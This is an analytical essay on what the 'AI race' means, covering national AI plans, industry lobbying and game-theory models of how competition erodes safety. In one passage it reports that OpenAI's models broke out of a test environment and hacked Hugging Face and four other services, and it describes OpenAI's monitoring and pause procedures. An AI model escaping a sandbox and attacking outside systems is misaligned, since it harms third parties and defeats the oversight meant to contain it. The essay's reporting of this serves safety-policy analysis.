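# The different competitions called the AI race, and which of them put safety under pressure

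## Four competitions called the AI race

The "AI race" usually means the rivalry among companies, and among countries, over artificial intelligence (AI). A politician who says "we must win the AI race" may mean any of four things: that the country must build the most capable AI models, attract the most investment, put AI to use sooner and supply it more widely than others do, or have the most computing power. Often the speaker means several of these at once. IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) summarises a July 2026 television interview in which President Trump predicted that "whoever's number one" would win, then turned to the electricity the industry needs and the power plants it is building. Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins."

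The reporters had asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, and the answer depends heavily on which race Trump had in mind. Slowing down may well mean falling behind in a race to build the best model first, but delaying the newest model by a few months may matter very little in a race between countries to make the best use of AI in their factories and hospitals.

### Who competes, and for what

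| Competition | Who competes | What a winner gets | Measures of a lead | Is there a finish? | Is one party's gain another's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Companies, with states behind them | The best model, or the first to reach some level | Test scores; months ahead | Disputed | For rank, yes; for the benefits, no |
| Investment | Companies; countries and regions | Capital; AI companies and data centres | Valuations; money raised or spent | No | Partly |
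| Adoption | Companies; countries | Users; productivity; foreign customers | Users, revenue, downloads, market share | No | Partly for companies; mostly not for countries |
| Compute | Companies and states | Chips, data centres, electricity | Chips; gigawatts of power | No | Yes while supply is short |

The *capability competition* is the rivalry to build the most capable AI models, or to reach some level of capability first. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, put China's best models "several months or more" behind the American ones. People disagree about whether anyone can win outright. Some treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match humans at most mental tasks, as a finish line, because they expect it to bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its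 holder dominate all rivals. A commentary on the website of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, denies that the race has "a clear end point or a shiny medal for first place". Rank is zero-sum because only one competitor can be in front, but one competitor's benefit from a good model need not be another's loss, and a catastrophe could leave them all worse off.

In the *investment competition*, companies compete for capital, while countries and regions compete for AI companies and data centres. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* cites a funding round in which investors valued Anthropic, one of the leading American laboratories, at $965 billion. Spending is another measure. Chan compared the $53 billion or more that the Chinese company Alibaba planned to invest over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026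 alone. When one region gets a data centre, another misses out on it, but total investment in AI can grow because investors can move money into it from the rest of the economy.

In the *adoption competition*, companies compete for users, and countries compete to spread AI through their own economies, which economists call *diffusion*, or to supply it to others. Who leads depends on the measure. Chinese companies let anyone download most of their leading models for free, and by Chan's account those models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. American companies earn far more from their models. One company's new customer is sometimes another's loss, though many people use both American and Chinese models. Countries have less to compete over when they spread AI at home. A hospital in Ohio can use AI to schedule its surgeons without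 taking anything from a hospital in Chengdu. Supplying AI to third countries is closer to ordinary competition for market share.

*Compute* is computing power for training, studying or running AI models. The *compute competition* is the rivalry to obtain chips, data centres and electricity or, unlike in the other three competitions, to deny them to a rival. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. David Sacks, while advising Trump on AI, wanted "a large compute differential" over China as well as a lot of American compute, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. The differential grows by the same amount whether the rival loses a chip or one's own side gains one. Supply can expand in the longer run. According to Chan, China added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. Chan also argued that the export controls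 had pushed China to build its own chip industry.

The four competitions reinforce one another, since compute costs money and good models attract users, but they have different leaders. By Chan's figures, the United States led in capability and capital in April 2026, while China led in downloads and in adding electricity. The two countries may also have different goals. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care and public services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that some Chinese executives, including the founder of the AI laboratory DeepSeek, do talk about AGI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, instead counts five races, one of them a "race to the bottom" on safety.

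### Why two careful laboratories might both hurry

A small invented example shows the logic behind the fear about safety. Laboratories A and B each have a business worth 6. A new contract worth 8 will go to whichever finishes its next model first, and they will split it if they finish together. Each can work carefully or hurry. If only one hurries, it wins the contract. Each laboratory that hurries also raises the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry, at an expected cost of 3 to itself and 3 to the other. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

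| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A hurries** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B is careful, A gets 10 by being careful and 11 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. A does better by hurrying in both cases, and so does B, because the table is symmetrical. They end up with 4 each, although both would prefer the 10 they could have had by being careful. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone switched to being careful, it would drop from 4 to 3. The game is also a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player has a choice that is better whatever the other does, but both players end up worse off by making it than if neither had.

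The trouble comes partly from an *externality*, a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. When A hurries, it imposes an accident cost of 3 on B and does not count it. It also takes B's half of the contract, but that is a transfer, because A gains what B loses. If each laboratory had to pay a levy of 3 for hurrying, equal to the accident cost it imposes on the other, hurrying against a careful rival would bring 8 instead of 11, less than the 10 from care. Hurrying against a hurried rival would bring 1, less than the 3 from care. Both laboratories would then choose care. A *common rule*, meaning a limit that binds every competitor equally, would have the same result. Neither remedy requires anyone to become more public-spirited. The table leaves out everyone outside the two laboratories, so the externality of a real accident could be much larger than 3.

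However, the dilemma depends on the numbers. If each laboratory's loss from an accident rises from 3 to 5, hurrying brings 9 against a careful rival, where care brings 10, and 0 against a hurried rival, where care brings 1. Each laboratory then has a self-interested reason to be careful, without a levy or a rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

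Who bears the risk also matters. In the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that plays "Unsafe" advances 1.5 steps in a round, while one that plays "Safe" advances 1. The unsafe company earns more in that round whatever its rival does, but the danger it accumulates threatens only its own winnings. The game therefore includes the temptation to hurry but cannot represent a contest in which one laboratory's mistake hurts everyone.

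### Racing pressure and other harms

*Racing pressure* is an incentive to take less care over safety to avoid losing ground to a rival. A laboratory may also hurry because its managers are impatient or think the risk is small, but that is not racing pressure, since it would then hurry even without competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formally divides the reasons for speed into impatience about the future, risk that falls on others, and the contest for a prize. A rough test for racing pressure is whether the laboratory would take more care if its rivals disappeared, or if all of them had to take the same care.

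In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Superville and Tang reported that Sacks replied that they were the people setting the pace and could simply "agree not to build it". In the table above, this is good advice if "agree" means a bargain that both laboratories will keep, but if it is addressed to only one laboratory, it is advice to accept 3 instead of 4. Racing pressure, if it exists, accounts for the difference between these two readings. It is an incentive, which a company can resist by accepting a worse outcome for itself.

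Competition does harm in other ways too. Brookings reports concerns that spending on data centres distorts the American economy and raises energy prices, and Superville and Tang describe alarm in both parties over farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. These harms may be serious, and some of the money may be wasted. But a data centre uses the same amount of water whether or not its owner tests its models properly. Whether the building boom is a disaster is therefore a separate question from whether it makes anyone careless about safety.

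### What safety costs a laboratory

Competition can put safety under pressure only because safety work takes time and resources. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Safety work on such a model begins long before customers see it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this work by stage. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. When its own staff start to use the model, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitors behaviour closely. When the public gets access, it adds protections against misuse.

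In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave an unusually concrete account of how safety measures had slowed its work. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

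Some safety measures continually take up compute and staff time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. A laboratory that monitored everything on a fixed stock of chips would therefore get about a sixth less useful work from them (1 ÷ 1.2 is 0.83). The 20% figure does not cover all of OpenAI's compute, and the company noted that it varies widely between tasks. Monitoring also takes staff time, which OpenAI did not quantify. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that laboratories should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of this kind, and its *Our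 first phase of embedded assessments* describes bringing in four outside organisations to check its models and safeguards.

Safety measures can also delay or reduce a company's income. In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Or a company can release a model with some abilities blocked or open to fewer customers. Morningstar's analyst advised prospective investors in Anthropic to watch for safeguards that slow product releases or limit what the company can earn from its most capable models.

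Stronger sandboxes also protect OpenAI's own network from attack, so even a company with no competitors would have reason to pay for them. The pause is more likely to have helped a rival. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that, in the week OpenAI announced it was slowing down, Anthropic's position was that its own most capable models needed no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A two-week pause hardly reduces a lead of several months over China, but it could decide which of two American laboratories is ahead when their models come out weeks apart. The leader may also have to add safeguards first. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a policy under which the company adds security and deployment safeguards as its models cross capability thresholds, and the most advanced laboratory would normally cross them before anyone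 else.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

People who argue about racing pressure draw on different kinds of evidence. Speeches and plans from government officials show which competition the officials believe they are in, or want voters to believe they are in, but are poor evidence about whether any laboratory tested its model less.

Formal models can establish what follows from a set of assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. It proves that, in this model, faster safety progress favours holding back over racing. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the two firms is a factual question that the proof doesn't settle, and the paper is tentative about extending its results to the United States and China.

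Experiments study real people instead of assumed decision-makers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is evidence of how people react to racing pressure, but not of whether AI companies face it, because the experimenters created the pressure by making unsafe development faster. Companies may also react differently, since volunteers playing for a small prize do not answer to a board or risk a lawsuit.

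Economic data have the opposite weakness. Figures like the $650 billion can show who leads, by how much, and whether the gap is closing, but they are weak evidence of motive. A company might place the same order for chips because it fears its rivals or because it expects enormous demand.

The record of what companies and governments have done is the only evidence that shows the real decision-makers facing the real stakes. It also has gaps. Companies have more reason to publicise a pause than a test they skipped, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in August 2026 without competitors. The closest substitutes are timing and stated reasons. For example, a company might weaken a commitment soon after a rival's release, or name competition as its reason for doing so.

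## What speeches, government plans and analysts mean by the race

Governments that talk about an AI race have also published plans for it, and the plans are more specific than the speeches. The main American document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Vice President JD Vance had presented the administration's thinking in Paris that February, in a speech transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). China's nearest equivalent is its "AI Plus" policy, set out by the State Council, the Chinese cabinet, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025).

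| Passage | Competition | What counts as winning | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plan, introduction | Adoption | The "largest AI ecosystem", and so the power to set global standards | Fewer regulations; faster development and distribution |
| US plan, on innovation | Capability and adoption | The most powerful systems, and a lead in using them | Fewer regulations; research; a "try-first" culture in industry |
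| US plan, on infrastructure | Compute | Enough electricity, chip factories and data centres | Faster permits; federal land for data centres |
| US plan, on exports | Adoption | Allies that build on American technology | Export packages running from chips to applications |
| US plan, on chip controls | Compute | Adversaries without advanced chips | Stricter enforcement; checks on where chips are |
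| Vance, on other countries | Adoption | Being their "partner of choice" | Lighter regulation abroad |
| Vance, on American industry | Capability and compute | The most powerful systems, built in the US with American chips | Protection of chips and models from theft |
| Vance, on spending | Investment | Over half of the world's AI spending in 2028 | An "open regulatory environment" |
| AI Plus, targets | Adoption | AI devices and agents above 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | AI in science, industry, consumer goods, welfare and government |
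| AI Plus, on computing | Compute | Breakthroughs in chips and very large clusters | A coordinated national computing network |
| AI Plus, on cooperation | Adoption | Open-source projects with international influence | Open models; help for developing countries |

David Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction to the American plan. They compare the contest with the space race, but the comparison doesn't fit their own definition of winning well. They define it as having the largest AI ecosystem, and a country could lose that lead within a year, whereas the Moon landing could not be undone.

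The White House also thinks slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in health care, holds the United States back more than a shortage of models. Among the causes it lists is a lack of "clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, some safety work would help the country win the adoption competition. The plan supports research into how models work for a similar reason, since armed forces struggle to use systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. It also provides for government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The push against caution comes in the passages on regulation, where the White House tells agencies to repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose rules might get in the way.

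Vance said more bluntly that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. As a statement about compute, the contrast is odd, because testing a model does not delay a power plant. His arguments against safety rules would apply even without a foreign rival. He said that heavy regulation could kill the industry in its infancy, and that large companies ask for rules to keep out small ones.

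AI Plus is mainly about adoption. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that AI Plus doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. These omissions are weak evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI, since a government with a secret AGI project would presumably leave it out of published plans. But Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a large state project would require. And according to Brookings, when Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chipmakers. It would probably have let the chips in if it were racing to build AGI.

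The British and European plans of 2025 belong more to the investment and compute competitions. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan, the British government promised "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning permission and power sooner, and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Both plans also encourage businesses to use AI. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the organisers hoped the Paris summit would bring money into European AI, and that President Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

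By 2026 some American officials were presenting victory in the race as a safety measure. Conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders after he appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Transformer notes that at about the same time, the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.

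### Sacks's test of winning

Sacks has offered an unusually clear test for winning the AI race, which is whether "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack includes everything from chips to models to applications, so his test is one of market share and applies to the adoption competition.

If Nvidia makes 100,000 extra chips and sells them to Chinese companies, the United States is closer to winning by Sacks's test, because more of the world's AI runs on American hardware. But the American lead in compute, which Sacks also wanted to be large, shrinks by 100,000 chips. If American companies bought the chips instead, that lead would grow by 100,000. Sacks replies that China will build its own chip industry faster if it cannot buy American chips. Even if that forecast is correct, market share and a lead in compute are still different goals.

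Executives disagreed about this at an event in September 2025. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to get American technology "out into the world". Both wanted the United States to win, but Amodei worried about what China could do with the compute, while Su worried about whose products other countries would use.

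Sacks's test gives a laboratory little reason to hurry unless its customers care about small differences in speed. Yet he has also used the race to argue against rules for developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said R1 showed that "the race was very competitive", and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 was evidence about capability. To conclude that the order would have made America lose by Sacks's own test, one has to assume that it would have delayed American models noticeably, that foreign customers would have left as a result, and that they would not have valued whatever assurance the order gave them.

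All this may be true of some customers. Brookings says Chinese models are popular abroad because they perform nearly as well as the best closed models at little or no cost. An American company that loses a customer to a free model will not win that customer back by releasing an expensive one two weeks earlier. At the same event, Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should take priority over regulation, and he could use the word "race" without saying which of the two competitions he meant.

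### Sprints, marathons and a lead at the frontier

Analysts have tried to describe the competition more precisely than as a single race. In his Brookings commentary, Kyle Chan argues that Chinese companies are mainly running races for efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more performance from limited chips and memory. One method is quantisation, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely, sometimes in only four bits each, so that the model needs less memory and may run on a personal device. Adoption, as Chan uses the term, means giving models away, building a community of developers and selling services around the models. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, phones, robots and delivery vehicles. He attributes these priorities to American export controls, which keep Chinese companies short of chips, and to Beijing, which steers the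 companies towards practical uses.

Adoption and physical integration are both about getting AI used. Efficiency is harder to classify. A laboratory that can train a given model on half the chips can also train a better model on all of them, so efficiency may be how a company with few chips competes on capability. By Chan's own account, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched two leading American models of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, on difficult reasoning tasks. Some of DeepSeek's efficiency may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though Chan thinks this explains only part of it. Chinese companies may put pressure on the leading American ones even if they care less about AGI.

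RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American national security circles imagine a sprint to AGI that will be over within a few years, when they should be preparing for "an AI diffusion marathon". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the United States will not beat China merely because OpenAI's models score higher than DeepSeek's. Kahl and Mitre distinguish the race to innovate from the races to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries use.

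Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants countries to compete for net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that hurries into a serious accident falls behind, so managing risk becomes a way to compete. This seems a sensible goal for a government, but nobody pays a laboratory according to its country's net benefits, so a company could still gain by hurrying even if the country as a whole lost.

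How people describe the race depends largely on how they expect AI to develop. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) distinguishes three groups. Sprinters expect AGI soon, and if they are right, the United States should go all out to get it. Marathoners expect AI to spread selectively, one sector at a time. Sceptics are reminded of the dot-com bubble, and if they are right, the country should avoid overbuilding. The groups could agree entirely about where China stands today and still recommend different policies.

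People who think the frontier matters most are usually sprinters in this sense. At a congressional hearing covered in AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, Representative John Moolenaar called it essential to keep "a decisive lead". Amodei holds a version of this view too, but he put it forward in an essay about slowing down, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in September 2026. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the central passage and disputes it. Amodei's argument is roughly this:

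1. Laboratories in democracies should slow down so that safety work can catch up.
2. If they slow by more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will pull ahead.
3. Those projects would then run the risk of losing control of their systems. If they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.
4. So the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

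The lead therefore limits how long developers can slow down for safety. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. If the lead is three months, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 would use up about 15% of it, assuming the pause delayed everything by the full two weeks. Amodei's rule also gives a safety argument for keeping chips from China, because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown.

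Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects to the third step, especially the word "lead". A country can be ahead in cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in hospitals without being ahead in the others. A lead is militarily dangerous only if it is in a specific capability that works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures and can operate at scale, and if it lasts beyond the next model release. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units as well as AI. Graylin similarly points out that getting a model approved for American national security work can take more than a year, several times longer than the lead he describes.

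This is a good reply to anyone who treats a leaderboard as a measure of power. It is weaker against someone who expects AI itself to speed up weapons research or factory design, because a lead in models would then spread to the other things on Bauschard's list. Amodei needs to show that this will happen before the lead ends, and in the passage Bauschard quotes he only asserts it. Whether any such lead could be decisive is a question for the formal models.

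Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. This objection fails because, in the quoted passage, Amodei mentions the control risk first and considers military domination only for the case in which China avoids it. Bauschard's worry about provoking China is stronger. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. In that case, a large American lead would allow more time for safety work but also give China a reason to act soon.

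### Belief and lobbying

The Transformer article draws mainly on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell about how the technology industry uses the race with China. Its evidence comes from newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, essays, campaign websites, submissions to government, political donations, officials' career histories and interviews with specialists on China.

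Companies have used the race to justify very different requests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments for the Action Plan, and gave beating China as a reason for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also found competitive language in Anthropic's and Google's submissions. Nvidia opposed export controls, arguing that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", while Anthropic wanted tighter controls so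 that China would not build powerful AI first.

Only one of these requests, the opposition to SB 1047, directly concerns how carefully a laboratory tests its models. A company can cite the race when asking for looser copyright rules without intending to test less.

The argument seems to work on politicians. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen said that policymakers he met in Washington favoured regulation until he brought up China, and then wanted to beat the Chinese. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. Neither source shows who persuaded whom, because Andreessen has an interest in appearing influential and the senators may have held the view before any witness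 spoke.

The Transformer article does not claim to know what the speakers believe. It accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns" and that others want contracts, looser rules or investment returns. In many cases, the two motives would lead to the same behaviour. For example, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in an essay that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Both sincere belief in the essay's argument and a desire for profit would lead to those investments.

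Private remarks are better evidence of what people believe. Axios reporters found that Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation back to China, which suggests that they meant what they said in public. The evidence about Altman suggests the opposite. According to the New Yorker, he warned intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's judgement, and there is no similar evidence about most of the other people in the article. The article also gives examples but no count of how often companies cited jobs, science or profit instead, so it cannot show how much of their lobbying relied on arguments about China.

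The critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the organisations that shaped Biden's chip controls, which the article discloses. Ó hÉigeartaigh has been making the case since at least 2018, when he and Stephen Cave warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" that race language could do harm by making cooperation harder and prompting the race it described. Other critical papers take their main quotations from his later work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", found other critics making the same complaints: that the story exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology and defence companies, and encourages militarisation.

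There is little direct evidence that the language is self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark matches how Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the harm to happen, but it is only one example.

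Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the actual race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. This further claim matters more for safety because, if it is true, the pressure to race could come from American competitors despite all the talk about China, and an American rule could bind nearly all of the racers. The speeches cannot settle whether he is right. When OpenAI invokes China in asking for looser copyright rules, it reveals what it wants and what it thinks will persuade officials, but not how many customers it would lose to Anthropic by testing a model for another month.

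## The basic race model and its five conditions

Suppose OpenAI will lose customers to Anthropic if it tests a model for another month. Whether it then tests less depends on how many customers it expects to lose, how much a failure would harm it, and how careful it expects Anthropic to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a short mathematical model of this kind of decision to work out how much safety competitors would give up if each reasoned correctly about its own interests. Several later papers extend the model.

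### One choice and one prize

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much care to take. The rules are:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
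- With probability s, the winner's AI works and the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0, including the winner.
- If the winner's AI works, each of the other teams gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much caution affects the result. If μ is 1, a totally safe team gives up points equal to the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams. If μ is 10, it gives up only a tenth of the gap, and caution rarely changes who wins.

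Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were roughly in this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams are all alike, they all choose the same safety level in the Nash equilibrium. To find it, suppose that every team has chosen s and one of them considers lowering its own safety by a tiny amount, ε:

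1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. When it wins instead of a rival, it expects s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es. The cut therefore brings it ε × es/μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n, and therefore

s = μ/(en)

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

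Teams take less care when enmity is high, because winning matters more to them, and more care when μ is high, because cutting safety helps them less. The number of teams matters because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. One of five equal teams would otherwise win only a fifth of the time, so it loses little by making its victories more dangerous.

When μ = 1, two teams with enmity 1 choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both choose total safety and there is no risk.

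The two teams with enmity 1 each expect a payoff of 0.5 when both choose total safety. If one of them lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to almost 60% and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Its rival then has a similar reason to cut safety. Both stop at a safety level of 0.5, where a team would no longer raise its expected payoff by cutting further. Each then expects 0.25, half of what it would have expected if both had stayed at total safety.

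### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
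| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. With two teams and enmity 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take the most risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two thirds, so the winner's safety level averages one third.

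When capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about being overtaken. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. At enmity 1, the second team will do this if it would still have any chance of success, so the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore accepts a 90% risk of disaster.

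The leading American laboratories are now much nearer to this case than to the ignorance of 2013, because they can test each other's released models, which sometimes come out weeks apart. In the model, a close race with public capabilities is the most dangerous kind. Nobody knows the right values of μ and e for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### Five conditions for racing pressure

A real competition may not resemble this one. It creates racing pressure in the way the model describes only if it meets five conditions, at least roughly:

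1. The reward depends on being ahead.
2. Safety costs position.
3. Much of the harm falls on others, or comes after the reward.
4. Whoever awards the prize does not reward safety.
5. Falling behind cannot be made good.

Repeating the calculation for teams that know nobody's capability, with μ = 1 and e = 1, but changing one assumption at a time, gives the following risks:

| Changed assumption | Two teams | Five teams |
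|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| Losing to a successful rival still brings half a prize | 0% | 60% |
| Each unit of safety costs half a point instead of one | 0% | 60% |
| A disaster costs the winner an extra 1, the value of the prize | 0% | 30% |
| The winner keeps a fifth of the prize even after a disaster | 75% | 100% |
| Customers give half a point of credit for each unit of safety | 0% | 60% |
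| Losers later catch up and earn half a prize | 0% | 60% |

Enmity determines how much the reward depends on being ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and calls the same quantity W, the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W. Enmity compares losing with a disaster, so it is low if second place is comfortable or if a disaster would be terrible. If disaster means human extinction, few managers would think a rival's success even a tenth as bad. At e = 0.1 and μ = 1, teams that know nothing choose total safety unless there are more than ten of them, and two teams that know everything run a risk of about 10% instead of 67%.

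So the model fits a race towards extinction rather badly, unless the competitors do not believe in the danger or dread each other's victory, as a government might if it expected the winner to dominate it militarily. The model fits better when the disaster is an accident that closes the industry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology. A company that would earn nothing if a rival won would do no worse under the ban, so its enmity is 1.

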